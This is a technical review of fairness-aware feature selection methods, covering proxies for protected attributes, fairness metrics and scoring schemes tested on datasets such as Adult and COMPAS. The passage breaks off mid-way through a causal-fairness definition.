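# Fairness-aware feature selection: methods, use of protected attributes, and the cost in accuracy

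## What fairness-aware feature selection does and how it is measured

Feature selection means choosing which of the available inputs, or features, a predictive model will use and discarding the rest, without altering the values of those kept. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, for example, may choose from dozens of facts about each applicant, such as income, job, address and past debts. Fairness-aware feature selection aims for decisions that are accurate and do not disadvantage people of a particular race, sex or age. Researchers call such characteristics protected attributes or sensitive attributes.

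Feature selection is older than the concern with fairness. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, listed three purposes for it: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. They distinguished it from feature construction, in which an analyst computes new inputs from the old ones, for example by replacing a cluster of similar variables with their average. Selection has the practical advantage of producing a list of named features that a loan officer or a regulator can read. Lenders already work with such lists. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting problematic features, they often sort their variables into green, yellow and red.

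### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

A filter method scores features from the data alone, before anyone trains a predictive model. An analyst might compute the correlation between each feature and the outcome and keep the ten highest. This takes only one score per feature, so filters need little computation, but they usually score each feature separately from the others. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed an example in which two features are each useless alone but separate two classes well together.

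A wrapper method trains a model on a subset of features, measures the result, and then tries another subset. Trying every subset is rarely feasible, since 20 features allow 2²⁰ subsets, a little over a million. Analysts therefore search step by step, either adding the most helpful feature at each round (forward selection) or starting with all the features and dropping the least useful at each round (backward elimination). Wrapper methods are useful for fairness because they can score subsets on any measure, including a gap between groups.

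An embedded method selects features while the model is being trained. The standard example is the lasso, a linear model that minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives some weights to exactly zero, and the features with zero weight drop out.

*KGroups* (2026), a paper on feature selection for biological data, rates filters low on both predictive performance and the computation required, wrappers high on both, and embedded methods in between. This is a rule of thumb, and Guyon and Elisseeff point out that a coarse search can perform better than a thorough one because a thorough search is more likely to overfit the training data.

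A method can be called "fair" in a paper's title without belonging to this field. *FairFS* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a "fair" feature selection algorithm for recommender systems, the software that picks products or advertisements for users. The paper uses "fair" to mean that the algorithm's estimates of each feature's importance are free of three technical distortions. The method does not involve social groups, and it uses gender and age only as ordinary inputs.

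### Other ways to make a model fairer

Most research on fair prediction does not focus on feature selection. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications and sorted their methods by when they intervene. Some methods change the training data. Reweighing, for instance, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they should be, such as members of a disadvantaged group with a favourable outcome. Others change the training process by penalising discrimination or setting a limit on it. A smaller number adjust the model after training, for example by applying a different cut-off score to each group.

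Plain feature selection changes only which columns the model receives. It doesn't reweight the records, change the model's objective or edit its outputs. The distinction is less clear for embedded methods, which can combine a penalty that removes features with a penalty for unfairness. Of the 123 publications that Hort and colleagues list under changes to the data, they cite three for removing features. The field is small by that count, but they searched for bias mitigation in general and may have missed papers described as feature selection.

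### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

The simplest approach, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the protected attribute and keep every other feature. It prevents a model from using the attribute directly, but it fails whenever other features carry the same information.

Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and that a lender approves everyone who lives there and no one else. The rule doesn't mention group, but it approves 80% of A and only 20% of B. A model can learn such a rule without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode tended to default. The data doesn't include skin colour, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals will too.

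A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the protected group. Income usually wouldn't count under that definition, because it helps predict repayment directly. Most research on feature selection uses the broader definition, under which income can be both a proxy and relevant to the outcome. *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025) gives income and type of employment as examples.

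Features can also act as a proxy in combination, even if none of them is a proxy alone. Suppose that people whose answers to two yes-or-no questions differ all belong to group A, and people whose answers match all belong to group B. If all four combinations of answers are equally common, neither answer alone gives any information about a person's group, but the two together determine it. An analyst who checks features one at a time would not flag either one. This is again Guyon and Elisseeff's example of jointly useful features, with the group in place of the outcome.

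### Recovering sex and race from the remaining features

How much information survives deletion is an empirical question, and researchers usually study it on a few public datasets. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, describe the main ones:

- Adult holds US census records from 1994 on 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
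- COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict rearrest within two years.
- German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers from 1973 to 1975 as good or bad credit risks.
- Communities and Crime gives social and economic figures for 1,994 US communities, with the rate of violent crime as the outcome.

Critics doubt how well such data represent real decisions, but nearly every method has results on at least one of them.

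Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting*, removed protected attributes from three of these datasets and then trained classifiers to predict sex or race from the remaining features. The classifiers were a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For Adult, they also prepared a version without sex, age, marital status, race, or any feature whose correlation with one of those exceeded 0.35. This left six features: education, occupation, class of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours.

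The table gives the best result for each dataset. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Attribute guessed | Share of larger group | Best accuracy | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, correlated features kept | sex | 68% | 86% | 0.94 |
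| Adult, correlated features removed | sex | 68% | 75% | 0.80 |
| Communities and Crime | race | 58% | 95% | 0.99 |
| German Credit | sex | 69% | 73% | 0.71 |

The accuracies mean little without the third column, because always predicting "man" would be correct about 68% of the time on Adult. The first Adult result is less surprising than it looks, because that version keeps a column on family relationships whose values include "husband" and "wife". The stripped version is a better test. Cornacchia and colleagues call the remaining predictive power high. That seems overstated for an accuracy seven points above the base rate, but an AUC of 0.80 is well above chance. Applying a correlation threshold to single features evidently leaves much of the information about sex in the data. The German result is weak evidence either way, with only 100 test cases, and the neural network there labelled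 everyone a man. In Communities and Crime, race describes a place, so the 95% doesn't measure how well the race of individuals can be predicted.

Removing features from the Adult dataset made all ten income models that Cornacchia and colleagues tested less accurate. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 83.8%, and logistic regression's from 81.0% to 73.7%. They also measured the gap between high-income men and high-income women in the chance of a correct prediction. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for three, including the random forest, where it grew from 0.022 to 0.070. However, the test set contains only about 160 high-income women, so chance alone could shift the gap by several hundredths.

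The strength of proxies varies a lot between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test and found an AUC of 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.98 for race in Communities and Crime, against 0.79 for age in German Credit and 0.69 for race in COMPAS. They then deliberately corrupted the training data by changing favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. On Adult, changing a fifth of these outcomes raised the gap in correct favourable predictions from 0.08 to 0.21, and changing all of them raised it to 0.55. On COMPAS, the same changes moved the gap from 0.17 to 0.21 and then to 0.15, with no statistically significant difference. This is probably because a model can only learn a prejudice against a group it can identify. When Ceccon and colleagues removed Adult's strongest proxies for sex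 one by one, the corrupted labels did less damage. Feature selection is therefore most useful as a remedy when proxies are strong and past decisions were themselves unfair.

### Two measures of fairness

Papers on feature selection mostly report one or both of two numbers. In the formulas below, $S$ is the protected attribute, $Y$ the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value.

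The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions:

$$\text{DPD} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B) \right|$$

In the northern district example, the difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. For more than two groups, *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used software package Fairlearn, defines it as the highest rate minus the lowest. Many papers call the same quantity the statistical parity difference.

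The equalized odds difference also takes account of what actually happened. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a favourable outcome, say those who would repay, whom the model approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who would default whom it approves anyway. The measure is the larger of the two gaps:

$$\text{EOD} = \max\left( |TPR_A - TPR_B|,\ |FPR_A - FPR_B| \right)$$

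A selection can improve one number and worsen the other. The counts below are invented, for 100 applicants from each group.

| Features used | Group | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | A | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56 |
| All | B | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38 |
| One removed | A | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 50 |
| One removed | B | 27 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 48 |

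With all features, the true positive rate is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.20 in both groups, so the equalized odds difference is 0. The demographic parity difference is 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18. Removing a feature cuts the demographic parity difference to 0.02, but the model then approves 70% of the people in A who would repay and 90% of those in B, and the equalized odds difference rises to 0.20. Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

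Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict because a group's approval rate depends on $r$, the share of the group that would repay. The approval rate equals $FPR + (TPR - FPR) \times r$. If both groups have the same error rates, their approval rates still differ by $(TPR - FPR)$ times the difference in $r$, which in this example is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Both measures can reach zero only if the groups repay equally often or the model approves people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate. On Adult, where 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, a model that made no errors would score 0 on equalized odds and 0.20 on demographic parity. Neither standard implies the other, although Fairlearn describes equalized odds as the stricter of the two.

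The choice between equalized odds and demographic parity depends on how far the recorded outcomes can be trusted. Equalized odds is calculated on the assumption that they are correct, so it inherits any prejudice in them. Demographic parity doesn't use them, but it can be satisfied even when one group is selected carelessly. Fairlearn repeats a textbook example in which a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully only in the first, which gives the second group a poor track record.

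Definitions also vary between papers. Le Quy and colleagues add the two equalized odds gaps, so their scale runs from 0 to 2, and the second model in the table would score 0.30 instead of 0.20. Cornacchia and colleagues use only the gap in true positive rates, which is called equal opportunity. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

### When a method needs the protected attribute

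Both formulas require someone to know which group each person belongs to. That is awkward for an organisation that never collected the information or that the law restricts from holding it. Methods differ in how much they ask for, and there are four stages at which they may need the attribute:

1. Selecting features, when an analyst scores, tests or compares them with group membership in view.
2. Training the model, when the learning algorithm uses group membership, typically in a penalty or a limit.
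3. Making predictions, when the finished system needs the group of each new person.
4. Checking the results, when an auditor compares outcomes between groups.

Prediction is the most demanding stage at which to use a protected attribute, because the organisation must ask every applicant for it as long as the system runs. For the other stages, a sample collected once may be enough.

If developers only delete the protected attribute, they need data on group membership only to check the results. A filter that discards features correlated with race also needs this data to select features. A wrapper that compares subsets by their demographic parity difference does too, even if none of the models it trains takes race as an input. An embedded method selects features during training. Cornacchia and colleagues included three fairness algorithms that use the protected attribute during training but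 not afterwards, whereas applying a separate cut-off to each group requires it at every prediction.

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes that most fairness methods assume the protected attribute is available throughout development and deployment. Feature selection often requires less access to it, since the finished model uses only the selected features. Every method must still be checked for fairness, and computing either measure requires group membership or at least an estimate of it.

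## Scoring features by their statistical link to the protected attribute

The simplest fairness-aware filter scores each feature separately on how well it predicts the outcome and how well it predicts the protected attribute. It then ranks features higher if they predict the outcome well and the protected attribute poorly.

Researchers at the credit-data company Experian built a filter of this kind to represent what practitioners might try. Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, rank the features by how well they predict the outcome, rank them again in reverse order of how well they predict the protected attribute, and mix the two rankings:

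$$\text{score}_i = (1-\lambda)\,R_Y(i) + \lambda\,\bar{R}_A(i)$$

$R_Y(i)$ is high when feature $i$ predicts the outcome $Y$ well, and $\bar{R}_A(i)$ is high when it predicts the protected attribute $A$ poorly. The mixing weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where only $R_Y(i)$ counts, to 1, where only $\bar{R}_A(i)$ counts. The analyst keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores.

Suppose a lender has four features. Ranked from best to worst predictor, the order for repayment is income, postcode, years in job, phone model, and the order for race is postcode, income, phone model, years in job. The best predictor of repayment gets four points and the worst gets one, while the worst predictor of race gets four points and the best gets one. The weight on the race points is $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the top two features are income and postcode. With $\lambda = 0.6$, they are years in job (3.2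 points) and income (2.8), and postcode comes last with 1.8. With $\lambda = 1$, phone model rises to second place, although it is the worst predictor of repayment. A high weight therefore rewards features for being uninformative. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between features, so a postcode that almost determines race scores the same as one that predicts race only slightly better than income does.

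Jones and colleagues compute each ranking from three measures: mutual information (explained below), an F-test that compares a feature's average between classes, and the feature's importance in a trained random forest. The weights are 0.15, 0.15 and 1, in that order. More than three quarters of the score therefore comes from a trained model, so the method is only loosely a filter. Their pseudocode attaches $\lambda$ to the outcome instead of the protected attribute and doesn't reverse the second ranking, so it would reward proxies if implemented as written.

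They tested the filter on three real and four artificial datasets, keeping 8 or 12 features and training a random forest on them. The Adult dataset has only 14 features, so keeping 12 removes just two. They judged the results comparable to those of other methods that change the data before training. But for 16 combinations of dataset and decision rule, they listed the most accurate model among those whose approval rate for one group was at least 80% of the rate for the other, and none of the listed models used the filter. An advantage of the filter is that it needs the protected attribute only to select features and check the results, not for training or prediction.

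### Mutual information and its three parts

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and 1 bit when $X$ determines the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Unlike correlation, it detects relationships of any shape and works for categories as well as numbers.

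A single score per feature may not show which of the feature's values are linked to the protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* describes a test that checks each value separately. On the Adult dataset, it flags "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female, whereas a mutual information score only flags the whole relationship column. Likewise, a single score for country of origin doesn't show which countries are proxies for which races. This detail matters to an analyst who would rather adjust a column than delete it. In the paper's experiments, adjusted columns carried less information about the protected group but kept most of their contribution to AUC.

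Mutual information between one feature and the group also misses combinations. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, therefore score sets of features. They start by splitting the information that two sources $R_1$ and $R_2$ carry about a target $T$:

$$I(T;R_1,R_2) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{shared} + \text{synergistic}$$

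Unique information is present in only one source. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives the example of shopping preferences, which may reveal something about a person's gender that their address doesn't. Shared information is present in both sources, as when one column is a copy of another. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together, as with an encrypted message and its key. The two yes-or-no questions in the previous section also give synergistic information, since each answer alone gives 0 bits about the group and the pair gives 1 bit.

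The information in one source alone is its unique part plus the shared part. That still leaves one quantity undetermined, so one of the parts needs its own definition. Khodadadian and colleagues adopt a 2014 definition of unique information based on conditional mutual information, $I(T;R_1 \mid R_2)$, which is what $R_1$ adds about $T$ when $R_2$ is already known. The unique information in $R_1$ is the smallest value of $I(T;R_1 \mid R_2)$ across all joint distributions of the three variables that match the data's joint distribution of $T$ and $R_1$ and its joint distribution of $T$ and $R_2$. The other parts follow by subtraction.

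### The accuracy and discrimination coefficients

Let $X_S$ be a set of features and $X_{rest}$ all the others. The accuracy coefficient is

$$v^{Acc}(X_S) = I(Y; X_S \mid A, X_{rest})$$

This is the information about the outcome that an analyst would lose by deleting $X_S$ and keeping everything else. It equals the unique plus the synergistic information in $X_S$. Plain mutual information would score a duplicate column as highly as if it had no duplicate, although deleting it loses no information. If the score counted only unique information, features that are informative only in combination with others would score zero.

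The discrimination coefficient multiplies three terms:

$$v^{D}(X_S) = \text{shared}(Y;\, A, X_S) \cdot I(A; X_S) \cdot I(A; X_S \mid Y)$$

The first term is the information about the outcome that the features share with the protected attribute. The second is how much the features reveal about the protected attribute, and the third is how much they reveal about it among people with the same outcome. Khodadadian and colleagues multiply the terms so that the coefficient is zero if the features are irrelevant to the outcome, unrelated to the protected attribute, or unrelated to the protected attribute once the outcome is known.

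Both coefficients apply to sets, but a ranking needs a score for each feature. Khodadadian and colleagues obtain one from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \text{others}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

If an analyst adds the $n$ features one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average rise in $v$ at the moment feature $i$ arrives. The final score of a feature is its accuracy value minus its discrimination value, with a weight $\alpha$ on the second:

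$$F_i = \phi_i^{Acc} - \alpha\,\phi_i^{D}$$

Averaging can give features the same Shapley value even when they differ in whether they can be safely dropped. Suppose two features are exact copies and either one determines a yes-or-no outcome. Deleting one loses nothing and deleting both loses 1 bit, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Now suppose instead that the outcome is "yes" exactly when the two features differ. Deleting either one or both loses the whole bit, so each again gets 0.5. An analyst can safely drop one feature in the first case but neither in the second. The accuracy coefficients reflect this difference, but it is lost when they are averaged into Shapley values.

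### Ranking the COMPAS features

Khodadadian and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute. They kept 5,334 records, 3,247 for African American defendants and 2,087 for white defendants, and grouped each of five features into two or three levels. The table combines their published coefficients into scores for three illustrative values of $\alpha$. Scores are in thousandths, with the rank in brackets.

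| Feature | Discrimination value (millionths) | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 5,000 | Score, α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior counts | 5.05 | 36.1 (1) | 10.9 (1) | −14.4 (4) |
| Length of stay in jail | 2.31 | 18.3 (2) | 6.7 (2) | −4.8 (1) |
| Age | 6.09 | 17.9 (3) | −12.6 (5) | −43.0 (5) |
| Gender | 1.68 | 4.2 (4) | −4.2 (3) | −12.7 (3) |
| Charge degree | 1.39 | 1.7 (5) | −5.2 (4) | −12.2 (2) |

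When $\alpha$ is 0, the score equals the accuracy value, and age and length of stay score almost the same. But age has 2.6 times the discrimination value of length of stay, and it drops to last place once $\alpha$ passes about 3,400. Prior counts have so much predictive value that they stay first until $\alpha$ reaches about 6,500, but they are fourth by 9,500. An analyst who wanted two features at $\alpha = 10{,}000$ would keep length of stay and charge degree, even though charge degree is the least useful of the five for prediction. Gender rises to third place because the calculation treats only race as protected.

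To test the coefficients, Khodadadian and colleagues trained a classifier on all five features and then on each set of four. They measured bias as the difference between the distributions of predictions for the two races, a measure similar to demographic parity. Removing age or prior counts left the least bias, and removing charge degree or gender barely changed the prediction error. Both results match the coefficients, as does a test on artificial data, repeated 100 times, in which removing the feature with the highest discrimination value gave the lowest bias. That feature had almost no predictive value, so removing it had little effect on accuracy. In COMPAS, however, prior counts are both the best predictor and the second most discriminatory feature, so removing them reduces accuracy as well as bias.

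These tests support the two coefficients separately, but not the combined score. Khodadadian and colleagues removed one feature at a time and didn't train a model on a subset chosen by $F_i$, so $\alpha$ had no role in the experiments.

### Problems with the combined score

A discrimination value of zero doesn't guarantee demographic parity or equalized odds. Suppose a flag on a credit file is present for 80% of people who would repay and 20% of people who would default, in both groups. The flag is independent of the group given the outcome, so the third term is zero, which makes the product zero. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, approving everyone with the flag accepts 56% of the first group and 38% of the second, as in the first model in the previous section. A feature that is unrelated to the group overall, but related to it among people with the same outcome, also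 scores zero and can break equalized odds.

The first term can also make the method miss discrimination. This term is the information that the features and the group share about the outcome, and it can't exceed the information the group has about the outcome. If both groups repay equally often, the group has no such information, so every feature gets a discrimination value of zero. For example, half of each group might repay, but a credit score might underrate the second group. If 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters have a high score in the first group, compared with 70% and 10% in the second, approving high scores accepts 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The score's discrimination value is still zero. Khodadadian and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the features influence the outcome and that the group affects it only through them. A biased measurement like this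 credit score doesn't fit that assumption, because the score doesn't make people repay.

The weight $\alpha$ has no natural scale either. On COMPAS, any value below about 3,100 leaves the ranking unchanged, and the theory gives no reason to try values that large. The right value also depends on the unit of information. Switching from natural logarithms to bits multiplies the accuracy values by 1.44 and the discrimination values, which are products of three terms, by 3.0, so the same $\alpha$ penalises discrimination about twice as heavily.

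Computation and data also limit the method. The Shapley value requires a score for every subset of features, so each extra feature doubles the number of scores, from 32 for five features to about a million for 20. Each score depends on an estimate of how the features, the group and the outcome vary together. Even the coarse version of COMPAS has 108 combinations of feature values, or 432 with race and rearrest, which leaves about 12 records per combination on average. With ten or twenty detailed features, most combinations would have no records.

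To score features, the method needs records that each contain the protected attribute, the features and the outcome. An auditor needs the attribute again to check the results, but training and prediction don't require it.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) takes up part of this approach. It scores a whole feature set by $I(Y;A \mid X)$, the information that group membership gives about the outcome once the features are known. A value of zero means that the features account for the entire difference in outcomes between groups. In one simulation, the true value is zero for any feature set that contains the variables influencing both group and outcome. The paper's estimates come with confidence intervals, unlike the COMPAS coefficients.

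Khodadadian and colleagues call a set with this property "path-discriminatory", and their first term reaches its maximum for such a set. So if income fully explains why one group repays less often, their approach treats income as the channel of discrimination, while the other treats it as an explanation. Which is right depends on whether income is a legitimate basis for the decision, and that can't be determined from the data. Computing $I(Y;A \mid X)$ also requires the protected attribute during selection.

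*Fairness-Aware Mutual Information for Feature Selection in Employee Attrition Prediction* (Alsaleem and Hasan, 2025) uses a simpler procedure. It ranks features by mutual information with the outcome, trains a preliminary model on the top-ranked ones, and rejects any subset for which the gap in true positive rates exceeds 0.05. The procedure is partly a wrapper method because it uses a trained model to evaluate subsets. On 1,470 employee records, six classifiers using the 27 selected features reached accuracies of 85% to 96%, with gaps in true positive rates between 0.005 and 0.05.

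This is weak evidence that the selection worked. Alsaleem and Hasan don't report results for the same classifiers trained on all the features, and 84% of the employees stayed, so always predicting "stays" would be nearly as accurate as the weakest classifier. The test set has only about 47 people who left, so one changed prediction moves the gap by more than two percentage points. The best result came from a logistic regression with its own fairness penalty, which needs the protected attribute for training as well as for selecting features and checking fairness.

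### Selection without outcome labels

Feature selection without an outcome column is called unsupervised. It usually aims to keep as much of the information in the full data as possible. A research team might use it to shorten a survey of two thousand questions before deciding what to predict from the answers.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection*, added a fairness term to this aim. Their method, FUFS, relies on kernels. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two records are, and applying it to every pair of $n$ records gives an $n \times n$ table. If people who are similar on the selected features are also similar on the full set, the two tables align. The alignment of tables $K$ and $L$ is $\rho(K,L) = \mathrm{Tr}(HKHL)$, where $H$ subtracts the averages and the trace adds up the products of matching entries. FUFS then minimises

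$$-\rho(K, K^M) + \alpha\,\rho(K^M, K^P) - \alpha\,\rho(K^G, K^P) + \beta\,(\|m\|_1 + \|g\|_1)$$

$K$ comes from all the unprotected features, $K^M$ from the selected ones and $K^P$ from the protected attributes. The first term rewards a selection that preserves the original similarities, and the second penalises one that resembles the protected attributes. $K^G$ comes from a second list, which holds features to set aside, and the third term favours putting likely proxies on that list. The vectors $m$ and $g$ hold a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature on the two lists, and $\beta$ keeps the lists short. The algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, then ranks the features by $m$.

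Xing and colleagues compared FUFS with five unsupervised methods that ignore fairness. They grouped the records into two clusters using only the selected features, and measured how often the clusters matched a known division, such as high-crime and low-crime communities. They also measured balance, the smallest share that any protected group has in any cluster. With two groups, the best possible balance is 0.5. The table gives FUFS first and the best competing result second.

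| Data | Protected attribute | Records | Features | Clustering accuracy | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | share of African American residents | 2,215 | 147 | 0.758 / 0.774 | 0.204 / 0.208 |
| Adolescent survey | sex | 6,504 | 2,793 | 0.553 / 0.562 | 0.407 / 0.380 |
| Google+ profiles | gender | 2,437 | 1,695 | 0.721 / 0.724 | 0.301 / 0.228 |
| Toxic comments | mention of women | 200 | 4,253 | 0.701 / 0.803 | 0.409 / 0.334 |

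FUFS had the best balance on three datasets, but it lost a little accuracy on two of them and a lot on the toxic comments. The Google+ result is the most convincing, because FUFS's accuracy and balance there both come from keeping 10% of the features. For the other datasets, Xing and colleagues report each measure at whichever percentage gave its best result. On the toxic comments, the accuracy comes from keeping 40% of the features and the balance from keeping 15%, so the table doesn't show that one selection achieves both. The second list does seem to collect proxies, since clusters built from its top features on Google+ had a balance of 0.000.

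The comparison doesn't include a random selection of features. Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues (2026), in *Worse than Random*, found that random selection outperforms many leading unsupervised methods. Beating five such methods is therefore weak evidence for FUFS, particularly on balance, which none of the five is designed to improve. Arshad, Rajabinasab and Zimek (2026), in *Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection*, object to the standard tests because they use labels to evaluate methods meant to work without them. This objection applies to the clustering accuracies here. FUFS doesn't use labels to select features, but a team without labels couldn't have computed those accuracies or used them to choose a percentage.

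Up to a constant, this alignment is a standard measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). In *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, Liu and Ruan (2024) question the common practice of choosing the features that maximise HSIC with the outcome. They contrast it with looking for a subset such that the other features add no further information about the outcome. Their analysis doesn't apply directly to FUFS, which maximises dependence on the full data rather than on an outcome, but it is a reason not to assume that the subset with the highest alignment is the best one.

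Kernel scores do have a computational advantage. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) shows how to compute exact Shapley values for scores such as HSIC in linear time, without going through every subset of features. On seven datasets, models using the top 20% of features ranked this way beat those using a specialised kernel method on five and tied on one. The technique can also attribute the difference between two groups to individual features, and the paper does this for men and women in a diabetes dataset. The paper doesn't combine feature ranking and group attribution into a fair selection method, although it provides the parts for one.

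FUFS needs the protected attribute to select features and to check the results. A model trained later on the selected features doesn't need it.

### Representing both groups equally well

While FUFS is designed to hide group membership, *Fair Column Subset Selection* (Matakos, Ordozgoiti and Thejaswi, 2023) aims to find features that describe both groups equally well. Its motivating example is drug discovery. If researchers reduce a genetic dataset to a few representative genes and most of the patients are men, the chosen genes may represent women badly, and any resulting drug may work less well for them.

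The method selects $k$ columns and uses weighted sums of them to reconstruct all the others. For a group with data $M_g$, the error is

$$\text{loss}_g = \frac{\|M_g - C_g C_g^{+} M_g\|_F}{\|M_g - (M_g)_k\|_F}$$

The numerator is the error left after the best reconstruction of the group's data from its selected columns $C_g$. The denominator is the smallest error that any $k$ dimensions could achieve, including dimensions that aren't columns in the data. Dividing by it keeps a group's loss from being high just because its data is hard to compress. Matakos and colleagues then choose the columns that minimise the larger of the two groups' losses.

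Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A good subset may not exist. If half the features vary only among men and the other half only among women, no set of $k$ columns can work well for both groups, and the only remedy is to select $2k$.

Matakos and colleagues therefore offer a guarantee that allows more columns. Each column has a leverage score in each group, which measures how much it contributes to the group's $k$ main patterns of variation. The scores in a group add up to $k$. If the selected columns' scores total at least $k - \varepsilon$ in both groups, neither loss exceeds $1/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, or 1.41 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Their algorithm adds the columns with the highest combined scores until one group reaches the target, then adds the remaining columns that score highest in the other group. It selects at most about 1.5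 times the smallest possible number of columns.

In practice, meeting the guarantee requires keeping most of the columns. For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the selected columns must account for 95% of the total leverage in both groups. This took 118 of 189 columns on COMPAS and 53 of 63 on German Credit. Matakos and colleagues therefore also tested methods that choose exactly $k$ columns without a guarantee. A greedy search, which adds whichever column most reduces the worse loss, usually did best. With 19 columns on COMPAS, its worse loss was 1.05, against 1.28 for the best of 100 random selections. With 10 columns on Adult, the best random selection was nearly as good, at 1.06 against 1.02 for the greedy search. The greedy search did not finish within 24 hours on some of the larger problems.

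Matakos and colleagues compared the best fair selection with the best ordinary one on three datasets small enough to try every subset. The ordinary selection usually reconstructed one group worse than the other. Correcting this mostly made little difference to the error over the whole dataset, but raised it noticeably on a heart disease dataset with five columns.

The method addresses the risk that a shortened dataset describes the majority and loses what distinguishes the minority. Low reconstruction error for both groups doesn't make decisions fair, however. The method uses no outcomes or predictions, and it doesn't screen out proxies. It may select a column closely tied to sex because that column is very useful for reconstructing others. The method needs group membership to select the columns and check the error for each group. Training a model on the selected columns doesn't require group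 membership, but reconstructing a new person's other values would, because each group has its own reconstruction weights.

Matakos and colleagues handle only two groups. *On Socially Fair Low-Rank Approximation and Column Subset Selection* (2024) extends the problem to any number of groups, with an algorithm that again relaxes both the number of columns and the error. Its requirements for group membership are the same, but it minimizes the largest total error of any group, without dividing each group's error by the lowest that group could achieve. Total error grows with the number of people in a group, so the largest group may dominate the choice of columns unless an analyst rescales the data first.

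## Testing whether a feature carries the protected attribute's influence

Data alone can't show whether income is a channel of discrimination or a legitimate explanation for unequal outcomes. Causal methods therefore require an analyst to name, before selection begins, the features through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect a decision. They then test whether each remaining feature carries the attribute's influence by a route that doesn't pass through the named features.

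### Causal graphs and admissible features

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a lending example, arrows might run from race to postcode, because of segregated housing, and from race to the length of loan people ask for. Every feature the model uses also has an arrow to the model's prediction.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. In the causal graph, this deletes the arrows into the variable but keeps the arrows out of it. If a lender gave everyone a 36-month loan, the loan's length would no longer depend on the applicant, but it could still affect repayment. Researchers write this intervention as do(length = 36) to distinguish it from looking only at people who chose 36 months.

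A rule that race must have no effect on predictions would exclude most useful models. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows a protected attribute to influence predictions through admissible features, which are those the analyst accepts as legitimate routes for that influence. In the paper's loan example, the type and length of the loan are admissible because they reflect the applicant's preferences.

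Let $S$ be the protected attribute, $A$ the admissible features and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. A classifier is causally fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(S=s),\, do(A=a)) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid do(S=s'),\, do(A=a))$$

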